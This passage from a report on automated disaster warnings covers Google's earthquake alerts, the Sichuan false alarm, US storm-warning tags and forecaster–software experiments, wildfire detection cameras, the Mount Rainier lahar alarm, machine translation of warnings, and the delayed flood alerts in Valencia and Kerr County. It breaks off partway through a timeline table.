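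The number of people the alerts saved is less clear. Simon suggests perhaps several hundred, while The Next Web says it is too soon to know. Mousavi, who works for Google and Harvard, said in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that the most straightforward evidence was videos in which an alert sounds and shaking follows 20 or 30 seconds later. These videos show that some people had time to act. But they come from people who survived and could post them, and those nearest the epicentre often felt the shaking before any alert. A better measure would be the share of people in the worst-hit towns who got a Take Action alert at least five seconds before strong shaking.

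### Sichuan, second by second

At 8.26am on 24 August 2026, an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck Yibin, in Sichuan. Five seconds later, the Institute of Care-life sent an alert for a magnitude of 7.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the institute's successive estimates. The last column applies Google's minimum of magnitude 4.5, for comparison:

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Error | Alert with a minimum of 4.5? |
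|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 3.0 too high | Yes |
| 6 | 6.4 | 1.7 too high | Yes |
| 7 | 3.7 | 1.0 too low | No |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.6 too low | No |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.8 too low | No |
| 17 | 3.9 (final) | 0.8 too low | No |

Waiting one second would still have produced a badly exaggerated alert. Waiting two would have prevented the false alarm, and with a minimum magnitude of 4.5, no alert would have gone out. Strictly, that would have been a missed alert, because the real magnitude was 4.7, but missing an earthquake of this size usually does little harm.

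A real magnitude 7.7 earthquake would make the wait more expensive. Assume that S waves travel at 3.5 km per second and that delivery takes one second:

| Distance from epicentre | Warning if sent at 5 seconds | Warning if sent at 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | none (0.3 s late) | none (2.3 s late) |
| 30 km | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 40 km | 5.4 s | 3.4 s |
| 60 km | 11.1 s | 9.1 s |
| 100 km | 22.6 s | 20.6 s |

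The blind zone's radius would grow from 21 to 28 km. If people need five seconds to react, those between about 38 and 45 km away would lose the most, because they would no longer have enough time. That ring covers roughly 1,800 square kilometres, and a magnitude 7.7 earthquake could do serious damage there. People closer in would have too little time even without the wait. For example, EMSC (2026), a European earthquake-monitoring centre, places the August epicentre 18 km from the town of Changning. S waves cover that distance in about five seconds, so the town would get no warning either way.

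The institute could avoid most of this loss by copying ShakeAlert's Alert Pause and holding back only the alerts to distant places. People near Yibin would still have received the false alert in August, but the rest of the province would not have.

Another option is to cap early magnitude estimates, because five seconds of data cannot reliably identify a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. If software capped estimates at, say, 6.5 for the first ten seconds, it could still immediately warn people near a real large earthquake, and false alerts would cover a much smaller area.

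A two-second wait would help only with errors that quickly correct themselves. Nevada's false magnitude of 5.9 never changed.

Longer waits may also reduce users' trust in a system. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 511 social media posts about the Marmara alerts and found that people tended to judge an alert's accuracy by whether it came before the shaking. But all the posts followed a real earthquake, and people who had just run outside because of a false magnitude 7.7 alert might judge accuracy differently.

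The institute apologised, promised to investigate, and said that some error is inevitable when software issues a warning before an earthquake has finished. That is generally true, but an error of three magnitude units is far outside the normal range, since the median error of Google's first estimates is 0.25 units.

### Who answers for a private alert

Google describes its alerts as a supplement to official systems. That is reasonable in Brazil, which has a national seismic network, but Venezuela had no public warning system to supplement. Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the decision to warn the public now lies with a private company. Because the alerts are automatic, he asked who sets the magnitude or intensity that triggers them; in most countries, Google does.

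When an alert goes wrong, public agencies have to deal with the consequences. In Brazil, São Paulo's Civil Defence had to tell people that it had not sent the alert. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, opened an administrative proceeding the same day, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). In Cuba, people first blamed Google for a false alert that came from another source.

Outsiders also struggle to find out what happened. Aderson Nascimento, vice-president of the Brazilian Geophysical Society, pointed out that nobody outside Google had seen the data or the algorithm. He also wanted a person to review such alerts. For earthquakes, the delay would remove most of the alerts' value near the epicentre. His complaint about access is harder to dismiss, because without the data Brazil's scientists could not tell whether the error was likely to recur.

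Google took much longer to explain its failure in Türkiye than public agencies did to explain theirs. Japan's agency held a press conference within an hour and a half of its false warning, and USGS published a partial explanation after about six weeks. Google first told the BBC that its system had "performed well" in Türkiye, and more than two years passed before its researchers described the failure in Science. In an earlier statement quoted by Android Authority, the company suggested that people might have been asleep or without an internet connection. Those explanations could account for little of the failure, because the system had sent only 469 of the alerts designed to wake people.

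Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated by the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, called transparency about performance "absolutely critical". The Decoder reported that Google had published no data on how the system performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake.

Government control would not by itself prevent such errors. Jo reports in *China Sichuan Province Earthquake Bureau 8.1 Earthquake... False Report* that in 2021 Sichuan's official earthquake bureau announced a magnitude 8.1 earthquake that had not happened. But a legislature or ministry can routinely demand an explanation from a public agency. A government could similarly require private operators to publish, within a fixed time, the estimates behind each alert, the area alerted and the cause of any serious error.

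### Whether private systems should use CAP

Google's public description of its system does not mention CAP. Phones can already display government alerts, so the question is whether Google should also exchange CAP messages with the authorities that send them.

Publishing a CAP copy of each alert would help those authorities respond. In August 2015 the Institute of Care-life sent out a false earthquake alert at 3.49pm, and passengers ran out of a railway station in Chengdu. The national seismographic network did not deny the earthquake until 5.27pm, and the provincial government confirmed the false alarm at 6.14pm, according to China Daily's *False quake warning sent to cellphones* (2015). If the authorities had received a copy at once, they could have compared it with their own readings within minutes. A "Cancel" message could then have carried the correction to every channel that had used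 the original.

However, a CAP message from a private sender could also spread an error. If a national gateway in Brazil had treated Google as an authorised sender, the false alert could have reached television, sirens and iPhones as well. It is safer to send copies only to officials, with the scope "Restricted".

CAP messages would be more useful to Google after an alert than before it. A seismic agency could send a cancellation, which Google's server could then pass on to the phones that received the alert. To check an alert before sending it, the server would need the raw seismic data, because an official message would usually arrive too late.

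### Coverage where no public system exists

Only seven countries have government systems that can issue earthquake warnings, according to Simon. The number of people with access to warnings rose from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion by 2025, mostly because of Android. Using phones that people already own costs a government almost nothing, while a network of seismometers can be too expensive for the countries that most need one. Without Google's alerts, people in Venezuela would realistically have had no warning in June 2026.

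Tobin worries that governments will decide they don't need to build their own systems because Google has one. This is plausible, but high costs were keeping countries from building them long before 2021, and he gave no example of a government that had changed its plans. The risk is probably greatest in countries that could afford a public network but haven't yet committed to one.

For those countries, phones are a poor substitute. Many of the largest earthquakes start far out at sea, where few phones are close to the source, whereas Japan has instruments on the seabed. Sparsely populated areas have too few phones for quick and reliable detection. Google's own alerts leave out iPhones. After a large earthquake, people pick up their phones, which makes aftershocks harder to measure. Google's system estimated one aftershock of the Marmara earthquake at magnitude 4.1 and sent no alert, while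 other networks' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9.

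## Software detects and a person decides: US weather warnings, wildfire cameras and lahar alarms

Storms, wildfires and lahars, unlike earthquakes, usually leave minutes for a human check, and in the United States a person decides whether to act on what the software finds. The software influences that decision by drawing attention to some threats before others, and the process is automated again once the person issues the warning.

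### How a damage tag decides whether phones sound

At 5pm on 25 June 2026, forecasters in Tulsa, Oklahoma, warned parts of four counties about a thunderstorm moving south-east at 25 mph. The National Weather Service's *Severe Thunderstorm Warning* (2026) gives the storm's position at 4.59pm, a minute earlier. It follows a fixed pattern, with separate lines for the hazard (60 mph gusts and hail the size of a half-dollar coin), the source (radar) and the likely impact (damage to vehicles).

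The forecaster also chooses a damage tag, a label that grades the expected harm. Software reads the tag to decide whether the warning should go to phones. The National Weather Service uses these minimums for thunderstorms, and either the wind or the hail is enough to qualify:

| Tag | Wind | Hail diameter | Phone alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("base") | 58 mph | 1 inch | No |
| Considerable | 70 mph | 1.75 inches | No |
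| Destructive | 80 mph | 2.75 inches | Yes |

A half-dollar is about 1.2 inches across, so the Tulsa storm stayed at the base level and set off no phone alerts.

Since about 2020, the National Weather Service has sent flash flood warnings to phones only if they are tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic". NOAA's *Wireless Emergency Alerts for flash flooding reserved for most life-threatening events* says the service had been issuing more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year, and that every one set off phones however severe the flood. Many people thought the service warned too often, according to its summary of the change. Base warnings, which have neither tag, still interrupt broadcasts and sound an alarm on weather radios. The service's office in Charleston, South Carolina, expected them to be its most common type.

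For thunderstorms, the tags had the opposite effect. No thunderstorm warning reached phones before 2021, when the service began sending alerts for the worst storms, those tagged "destructive". The service issued 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings in 2025, according to Graham, more than four times the number of flash flood warnings. Sending all of them to phones would have given people far more reason to switch alerts off.

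The tag requires a second human decision, which is difficult for floods. Wind and hail have measurable thresholds, but the weather service acknowledges that flood impacts are hard to define objectively because they depend on local roads, buildings and population. If a forecaster correctly warns of a flood but underestimates the damage, phones in the valley receive no alert. The forecaster can raise the tag later, which triggers the phone alert, but some of the lead time will have been lost.

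### Experiments on sharing the work

At its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, NOAA has tested how forecasters and software could share the earlier decision of whether to warn at all. Working forecasters there try new tools on live storms and on recordings played back in real time. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four rounds of tests between 2014 and 2017, with 30 places for forecasters and 27 for emergency managers, who used the forecasts to make simulated decisions such as when to sound sirens.

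For thunderstorms, the software drew an outline around each storm, projected its path and estimated the probability of severe weather, updating all three about every two minutes. Forecasters could keep or replace each part, which gave four levels of automation:

| Level | Who controls the storm's outline | Who controls the rest of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Forecaster or software, item by item |
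| 3 | Software | Forecaster or software, item by item |
| 4 | Software | Software |

From 2016, every outline the software produced for a severe storm began as an "advisory", and only a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning. The system could therefore track dozens of weak storms without anyone's help.

Forecasters tended to leave weak storms at level 4 and to take full control of the most dangerous ones. In 2015 they made about 60 per cent of their forecasts entirely by hand. In 2016 they used level 3 for more than 80 per cent of them, although the algorithm had hardly changed. Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the tools, so the figures are a poor measure of how much forecasters trusted the algorithm.

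The probabilities are better evidence of trust. Forecasters accepted the software's initial probability only about 5 per cent of the time in 2016 and about 30 per cent in 2017, after developers added an explicit prediction of how the probability would change. Forecasters also rewrote the accompanying text in more than 80 per cent of cases. The rewriting was probably worthwhile, because all six emergency managers who ranked the parts of a forecast in 2017 gave the forecaster's written discussion ten out of ten. They ranked the probabilities lower.

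Forecasters continued to handle tornadoes manually. In 2015 the software marked so many areas of rotating wind that forecasters deleted its outlines and started again. Manual work is feasible because an office rarely has many tornado warnings in force at once. Even at the busiest moments of an outbreak, the number was four or fewer in about 93 per cent of cases.

That is close to what one person can manage. James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the nine forecasters who took part in 2016, who said they could comfortably handle four or five threats at a time. The forecasters rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100:

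| Hazard | Automated first guess? | Average workload | Average time per update | Threats handled per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | No | 58 | 303 seconds | 4.3 |
| Severe thunderstorm | Yes | 44 | 163 seconds | 7.3 |
| Lightning | Yes | 47 | 189 seconds | 14.5 |

Automation may explain part of the difference, but tornadoes are also deadlier and require closer analysis. The ratings varied widely, and nine people is a small sample.

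In the same experiment, automation sometimes created work for forecasters. When storms merged or split, the software sometimes replaced an outline that a forecaster had edited, which also erased the forecaster's notes. Forecasters who took over part of a forecast had to maintain it until the threat ended, so they hesitated to intervene even though the system allowed it. The following year, developers added a way to hand control back to the software.

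Ling, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Role of Automated Guidance when Forecasters Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information* that forecasters trusted their own analysis when it conflicted with the software's. But they relied on the software more often for lightning, which they had little training in forecasting. They also worried that less experienced colleagues would trust the software too much. Automation bias may therefore be strongest where reviewers are least able to catch mistakes.

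### Automated probabilities in forecast offices

Since the tests, some working forecast offices have started using the software. Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues (2025), in *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information*, evaluate a fully automated version from June 2023 onwards. Every two minutes, it draws a plume ahead of each threatening storm, showing the probability of severe weather over the next hour or of a tornado over the next 30 minutes. Forecasters see the plumes beside their radar images, but the public does not.

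The plumes have real skill, although the tornado probabilities are too high at every level. One measure of skill is the critical success index:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect system scores 1. On the night of 27 June 2025, when several tornadoes struck North Dakota, the tornado plumes scored about 0.42 whether the threshold for counting a plume as a warning was 80 or 90 per cent. The two thresholds would have had very different consequences. Scaled to 100 tornadoes, the results are:

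| Threshold | Tornadoes caught | Tornadoes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 85 | 15 | about 104 |
| 90 per cent | 53 | 47 | about 26 |

The index gives equal weight to a missed tornado and a false alarm. Few people would, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to warn of one more tornado. An authority could decide this in advance by setting a threshold, as earthquake agencies do. At present forecasters decide storm by storm, and in recent tests they typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities between 25 and 60 per cent.

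The North Dakota storms also show what waiting for a person can cost. Calhoun and colleagues give these times, in UTC, for three of them:

| Storm | Tornado probability had reached at least 50 per cent | Forecaster's tornado warning | First tornado report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 00:22 | 00:38 | 00:41 |
| Second | 03:18 | 03:25 | 03:25 |
| Third | 03:01 | 03:04 | 03:14 |

An automatic warning at 50 per cent would have gone out 16 minutes earlier for the first storm, seven minutes earlier for the second and at least three minutes earlier for the third. For the first storm, people would have had 19 minutes of warning instead of three.

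This is not enough to justify automatic tornado warnings. The software handles isolated rotating storms like these best, yet even with a threshold of 80 per cent, more than half of that night's alarms would have been false. Later in the event, stray radar reflections produced misleading probabilities. But the results do support requiring a forecaster to look at a storm as soon as its tornado probability passes 50 per cent. One forecaster reported that a rising probability had led them to look more closely at a storm and then issue a tornado warning.

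The software's main weakness was storm motion, which accounted for about three-quarters of forecasters' complaints about the severe weather plumes. One forecaster saw plumes pointing opposite to the prevailing storm motion. The developers also had to filter out false tornado detections caused by wind farms. A meteorologist can usually dismiss such errors at a glance, so a brief human check is unusually valuable here.

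The next step may be a "warning recommender", which would propose the area for a severe thunderstorm warning and leave the forecaster to accept or change it. Calhoun and colleagues suggest starting with a default threshold of 40 to 60 per cent and adding tornadoes later. They intend the recommender to save time on routine storms so forecasters can concentrate on complex ones, but they warn about automation bias. That risk is probably greatest with routine storms, because a forecaster who has accepted 30 sensible proposals in a row may not examine the next one closely.

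The recommender would run in Hazard Services, new software for writing warnings. Forecasters in St. Louis used a version of the software in March 2025 to issue 20 tornado warnings and 30 severe storm warnings over four days, according to NOAA Global Systems Laboratory's *A new hazardous weather warning system proves its mettle*. By September 2025, 14 offices were testing the latest version, and NOAA had scheduled April to June 2026 to install it nationwide.

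In 2026, software tracks storms, estimates probabilities, fills in templates and routes finished warnings. A forecaster decides whether to warn, where to draw the boundary and which damage tag to use.

Better forecasts could make that decision less rushed. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026) describes how forecasters in March 2025 used Warn-on-Forecast, an experimental system that repeatedly simulates how storms will develop, to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. A few minutes of human review would take up little of that time.

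### Warning areas that move with the storm

Forecasters can shrink the area a US storm warning covers but not extend it, so a storm that leaves the area needs a new warning. NOAA Global Systems Laboratory's *New Threats-in-Motion tackles erratic storms* (2023) describes a tornado near Lockett, Texas, that was moving north-east on 4 May 2022 before it turned sharply left into the town.

Threats-in-Motion is a proposal to make the warning area move with the storm. *National Weather Service Severe Weather Warnings as Threats-in-Motion* (2021) presents it as a first stage towards warnings that include continuously updated probabilities.

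The main benefit is fairer lead times. Suppose a storm moves at 25 mph, like the one near Tulsa, and a forecaster issues a one-hour warning that extends 25 miles ahead. A town 24 miles away gets 58 minutes' notice, but a town 26 miles away is outside the warning area. If the forecaster issues the next warning only when the first expires, the second town gets just over two minutes. If the warning area moved with the storm and always reached an hour ahead, both towns would get close to an hour. The software could also remove places from the warning as soon as the storm had passed them.

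A warning that moves with the storm would change what the forecaster approves. The forecaster would approve the storm's speed and direction rather than review every place inside a fixed boundary, and software would then add new towns until someone intervened. The forecaster would still be in the loop for the first warning, which needs approval, but would be on the loop for each extension, which goes out unless the forecaster stops it.

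Storm motion is therefore the most important thing to check, and it is also what the automated plumes most often get wrong. If the estimated direction of a 25 mph storm is off by 20 degrees, its predicted position an hour ahead is off by about nine miles. *Emergency Manager Preferences for Rapidly Updating Severe Weather Warnings* (2025) examines this problem, including the effects of changes in estimated motion and long gaps between forecasters' updates. A town near the edge could enter the warning, leave it and enter it again within minutes. One solution would be to let software add places automatically but require a forecaster's approval to remove any that the storm has not yet passed.

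CAP can already represent a moving warning as a series of "Update" messages, each with a new polygon. Handling these updates on phones is harder, because phones would need to alert people newly inside the area without repeatedly sounding for those already there.

### Wildfire cameras

California uses software to detect smoke and people to confirm it. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of cameras on hills and towers, and software from DigitalPath searches the images. Microsoft, in a promotional feature about the network, puts the number at more than 7 million images a day. When the software detects a possible fire, it compares views from different cameras to find the location and sends an alert within minutes.

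The alerts go to all 21 emergency command centres of CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency. Trained staff review and validate every one, Phillip SeLegue of CAL FIRE told the Santa Barbara Independent (*AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*). Duty officers then send crews and equipment. Smith (2023) reports in *As California Fires Worsen, Can AI Come to the Rescue?* that a text message woke one battalion chief just before 3am with the news that an "anomaly has been confirmed in your area of interest".

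In 2025 the camera system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires, and more than half of those alerts came before any emergency call, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*. CBS News reported a share of 40 per cent for the system's first summer, in 2023.

How much time this saves is less clear. Microsoft gives a maximum of two and a half hours, but an average would be more useful. The gain is largest in remote areas, where a fire may go unnoticed for a long time. CAL FIRE battalion chief Brent Pascua said in OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026) that crews had put out a few fires without ever receiving an emergency call.

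CAL FIRE's figures cover only fires, so they don't show how many detections were false. FireRescue1 reports that the software can't always tell smoke from dust storms or clouds. With so many images, one false detection per million would mean seven a day, or about 2,600 a year, compared with 3,600 real fires. One per 100,000 would mean about 26,000 a year, and staff would reject about seven detections for every fire they confirmed.

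Human review makes sense here even if most detections are false, because a person can check a live camera image in moments and an early detection can gain many minutes. A mistaken approval sends a fire engine to a dust cloud, but it does not frighten the public, because a detection only starts a firefighting response. Local officials decide separately whether to tell people to leave.

The arrangement also gives people a task they can do well. Dispatch staff used to watch camera feeds for hours, and the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program* lists reducing their fatigue among the system's aims. Now the software monitors the feeds and staff check whether the images it flags show smoke. When someone marks a detection as dust, the software becomes less likely to report similar dust as smoke, so the same review provides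 both real-time and systemic oversight.

Staff have a harder time catching missed fires in this kind of review, because they see only what the software has flagged. Emergency calls remain an important independent check, especially for fires that a ridge hides from the cameras.

### The Mount Rainier lahar alarm

A lahar from Mount Rainier, a volcano in Washington State, could reach towns where tens of thousands of people live. The town of Orting stands on the deposits of a lahar that came down the Puyallup valley about 500 years ago. Geologists have found no eruption that would explain that lahar, so it may have started as a landslide. A similar lahar could come without the days or weeks of volcanic unrest that usually precede an eruption.

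USGS and Pierce County therefore installed a detection system in 1998 and have since expanded it. Instruments along the valleys measure ground vibration, and newer stations also record low-frequency sound. A lahar makes the ground shake strongly and continuously, and the shaking reaches one station after another as the flow moves downstream. Shaking from an earthquake reaches all the stations within seconds and soon fades. When software detects the lahar pattern, it automatically alerts emergency officials, who can then sound sirens and order an evacuation.

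In USGS simulations of a large landslide on the volcano's west side, the lahar reaches Orting about an hour after it begins. The time available to confirm an alarm is much shorter:

time to confirm = arrival time − time to detect − time to deliver the warning − time to evacuate

Suppose a lahar takes an hour to reach the valley floor. If the software needs ten minutes to recognise it, sirens and phones take two minutes to deliver the warning, and people need 40 minutes to walk to high ground, officials have eight minutes to decide. If they take 15, the slowest people will still be on the valley floor when the lahar arrives.

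Eight minutes is enough time for an official to check whether the next station downstream has started to shake, look at a camera if there is daylight, and phone a volcanologist. A false evacuation would send thousands of people, including schoolchildren and hospital patients, onto a few roads and bridges, and could make them slower to leave the next time. Small debris flows are also common on the mountain and rarely threaten the towns, so officials need to judge how large a flow is as well as whether one is happening.

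The official may keep looking for certainty after those eight minutes have passed. A time limit would prevent this. For example, the sirens could sound automatically after five minutes unless someone had found positive evidence that the alarm was false. This would also protect the town if the duty officer could not be reached.

No single limit would suit the whole valley. People who live or camp near the volcano might have only about ten minutes before the lahar arrives, and under the assumptions above, the software would use all of that time. Their only warning may be feeling the ground shake or hearing a roar.

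### Machine translation and drafting

US forecasters now also use software to translate warnings into languages that many of them cannot read, so those forecasters cannot check the text by reading it as they would in English. The National Weather Service long issued warnings almost exclusively in English, according to *NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (Watts, 2026), a sceptical blog post that points to a new study of the agency's use of AI to translate them.

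The service began publishing experimental AI translations in 2023, using software from the company Lilt. It started with Spanish and Chinese and later added other languages. Forecasters who spoke those languages trained the software on weather terms, and NOAA said the software cut translation time from an hour to ten minutes. That helps greatly with a hurricane forecast, but ten minutes would use up most of a tornado warning's average 13-minute lead time, so a tornado warning's translation has to go out almost immediately, with little or no human review.

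Review also requires someone who knows the language. A forecaster in Tulsa who approves a Vietnamese warning without being able to read it is responsible for the text but cannot check it for mistakes. In such cases, bilingual reviewers can do more good by checking the system before a storm and sampling its output afterwards.

Templates make this practical. The Tulsa warning consists mostly of standard phrases, with gaps for the place, time, wind speed and hail size. Translators can check each phrase once, and software can then fill the gaps without translating anything new. In 2023, the Federal Communications Commission chose this approach for multilingual phone alerts and planned for phones to store prewritten alerts in 13 languages besides English.

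CAP also limits the damage from a bad translation because software can copy the polygon, expiry time and grading codes unchanged from one language's info block to the next. A mistranslated headline then cannot change which area is alerted or how long the warning lasts. This protection works only if the language model cannot edit the coded fields. A model that drafts the entire message can enter the wrong polygon or severity code, and the gateway will not detect the error.

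The same distinction applies when AI drafts an alert in English and chooses its zone, as Lyahou proposed in Rome. Errors in the text may confuse recipients, but if the zone is wrong, some people in danger receive no warning. The person approving the draft should therefore see the area on a map before reading the text.

The instruction field most needs protection. Software can easily confirm that every number, time and place name in the English text also appears in the translation, but it is less reliable at noticing when the translation omits the "not" in "do not drive through water". For a flash flood, it is safer to select the instruction from phrases a fluent speaker has already approved and to use machine translation only for the description of the storm.

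## Approval that came too late: the floods in Valencia in 2024 and Texas in 2025

Flash floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024 and 117 in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025. In both places, forecasters had warned of the danger hours ahead, and officials had far more time to decide than anyone has in an earthquake. In Valencia, senior officials held back an alert while they discussed its wording and who should hear of it first. In Kerr County, the officials in charge were asleep or out of town, and the county's own alert went out at least 39 minutes after a firefighter asked for it.

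### Valencia: from the red warning to the phone alert

On the day of the flood, Valencia's regional government, the Generalitat, decided when to use ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast service. The region's emergencies minister, Salomé Pradas, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, led the response with an emergency committee called Cecopi. A technician told the investigating judge that Pradas had ordered staff not to send the alert until she authorised it, according to *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara.

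The Valencia storm came from a DANA, a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that can cause very heavy rain. *DANA del 29 de octubre de 2024*, a report by the Spanish weather agency, AEMET, covers the forecasts from nine days before the storm. At 7.31am on 29 October, AEMET phoned the region's civil protection service to say it had raised its warning for the southern coast of Valencia from orange to red. It phoned again five minutes later because a computer system had wrongly placed the red warning in the northern interior. The environment ministry's chronology, MITECO (2024), records both calls. Between 7am and 8am, operators on the emergency number, 112, took 569 calls, according to a book published by Bromera.

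The greatest danger came from the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through Paiporta and other towns south of the city of Valencia. TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025) describes a video recorded before 2pm in which Pradas says the ravine worries her most, while a technician lists the towns it could flood. The central government's delegate, Pilar Bernabé, had offered Pradas troops from the Military Emergency Unit at 12.23pm, and Ara reports that Pradas accepted at 2.53pm.

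The water in the ravine fell during the afternoon. When Cecopi met at 5pm, its members were more concerned about the Forata dam on the Magro, a different river. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, raised the idea of an alert early in the meeting. Shortly after 6pm the central government also asked the Generalitat to send one, according to Ara. An official in Bernabé's office later testified that Madrid had phoned her to ask why no alert was going out (Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA*).

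Suárez testified that the text was ready at 6.38pm and that a technician entered it into the ES-Alert system. According to Ara, he said that Pradas, Argüeso and the director general of emergencies then stopped the process because they wanted to tell the mayors of the affected towns first. He also said that staff set up a video call for the mayors, but nobody joined it (TodoAlicante, 2025). Pradas also doubted whether she had the legal power to order people to stay indoors.

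Meanwhile, the water in the ravine was rising very fast. At 6.43pm the Júcar river authority, which runs the gauge there, e-mailed a reading of 1,686 cubic metres per second, its first message about the ravine in two and a half hours. At 7pm Bernabé told Pradas that towns south of the city were flooding, and Pradas replied that she already knew, according to Ara. The committee then decided to alert the whole province instead of only the towns that a dam failure would threaten.

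The alert sounded on phones in Valencia at 8.11pm, 93 minutes after the first text was ready. Most of the victims were already dead. According to Bromera's book, the largest number of deaths occurred between 7pm and 8pm.

Checking the message caused very little of the delay. The judge found that a technician validated it in 2 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. That is about 3 per cent of the 93 minutes. Officials spent much of the rest on matters they could have settled months earlier, such as whether mayors had to be told first, what the law allows the region to order, and how to word the message in Valencian and Spanish.

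### What the message told people to do

Suárez said Pradas had asked to change the wording from a request to suspend all travel to "please avoid", so that it would sound less like an order. Pradas has since admitted that she wrote the notes on the draft (Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*). The judge's file also contains messages in which José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to regional president Carlos Mazón, told Pradas not to confine the entire province.

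The final message advised people to avoid travel, which was sensible for anyone about to drive but did not help people in ground-floor flats or underground garages. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, called the alert "notably late" and wrong in its content, because many victims had died at home, in garages or in the street.

It is hard to say how many people an earlier alert would have saved. The 6.38pm text was meant for towns below the Forata dam, which do not include Paiporta. If the technician had sent it immediately, many of the people in greatest danger might not have received it. The judge makes a stronger case for an alert at 5.20pm, which she argues could have drawn on Suárez's warning and told people to move to higher floors. That was 100 minutes before the deadliest hour began, but the alert would have helped only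 if it had covered the towns along the ravine.

Uncertainty about which areas to warn was still a poor reason to wait. ES-Alert can send more than one message, so the Generalitat could have warned the towns below the dam at 6.38pm and the rest of the province as soon as the danger from the ravine became clear.

### The judicial inquiry

The judge is investigating Pradas and Argüeso for alleged reckless homicide and injury. Pradas lost her post in November 2024, and Mazón announced his resignation a year later. The case was still under investigation in November 2026, and no one had stood trial.

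Pradas argues that the Generalitat did not have enough information to warn the public. After Miguel Polo, the head of the river authority, testified, she asked the judge to drop the case, saying his evidence supported her. The judge refused and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" of negligence, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. The judge also criticised the failure to keep watch on the ravines.

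The gap in the river authority's messages gives the defence some support. The video from before 2pm shows that Pradas knew the ravine was dangerous, but not that she knew how high the water was at 6pm. Her position is weaker for the period after 7pm, because by then Bernabé had told her that towns were flooding, and the alert was not sent for another 71 minutes.

A Congress inquiry questioned Pradas in December 2025. When a member asked whether she had any training in emergencies, she began her reply by referring to the open court case (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025).

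Mazón was at a long lunch with a journalist that afternoon and missed two calls from Pradas. He reached the emergency centre at 8.28pm, 17 minutes after the alert. Messages that his national party leader gave to the court show Mazón describing the worsening disaster from 8.08pm onwards, according to El Cronista. *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) reports that Mazón is still a member of the regional parliament, which gives him special legal protection. He takes part in the case but is not formally a suspect. In September 2026 the judge wrote that Mazón's account in his defence incriminates Pradas (*La jutgessa sosté que la "tesi exculpatòria" de Mazón inculpa Pradas*, Diari La Veu, 2026).

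The judge's more recent rulings cover the alert's content as well as its timing. In October 2026 she found "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district on the edge of Valencia city. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that she blamed both their ignorance of their own powers and their wording of the alert. She wrote that an alert telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives there (Barrionuevo (2026), in *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*). In November she added that confinement was the wrong measure for people on ground floors and in garages (Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). If she is right, a prompt order to stay at home could also have killed people.

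### Kerr County: federal alerts and county alerts

In Texas, two separate systems could warn people along the Guadalupe River. The National Weather Service issued federal warnings, and certain types went to phones automatically. FEMA, which runs the IPAWS gateway, does not review or approve these warnings. Kerr County had its own service, CodeRED, which sends texts and recorded calls to phones on its lists. Someone at the county had to start each CodeRED alert.

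The table combines times from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) with local records and testimony from *Flood timeline* (2025) by KSAT, a San Antonio television station.

| Time on 4 July | National Weather Service | Kerr County |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14am | Flash flood warning; phones sound | |
| 3.19am | River flood warning, Hunt to Kerrville; no phone alert | |
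| About 3.30am | River flood warning, Kerrville to Comfort; no phone alert | First flood-related emergency calls |
| 3.39–3.43am | Forecasters phone the emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office | No answer |
| 4.03am | Flash flood emergency near Hunt; phones sound | |
| 4.22am | | Firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4.32am | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office | |
| 5.01am | | CodeRED alert goes out, according to the sheriff |
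| 5.34am | Flash flood emergency, Hunt to Kerrville; phones sound | Earliest CodeRED alert that KSAT could confirm |
| 6.19am | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator | |

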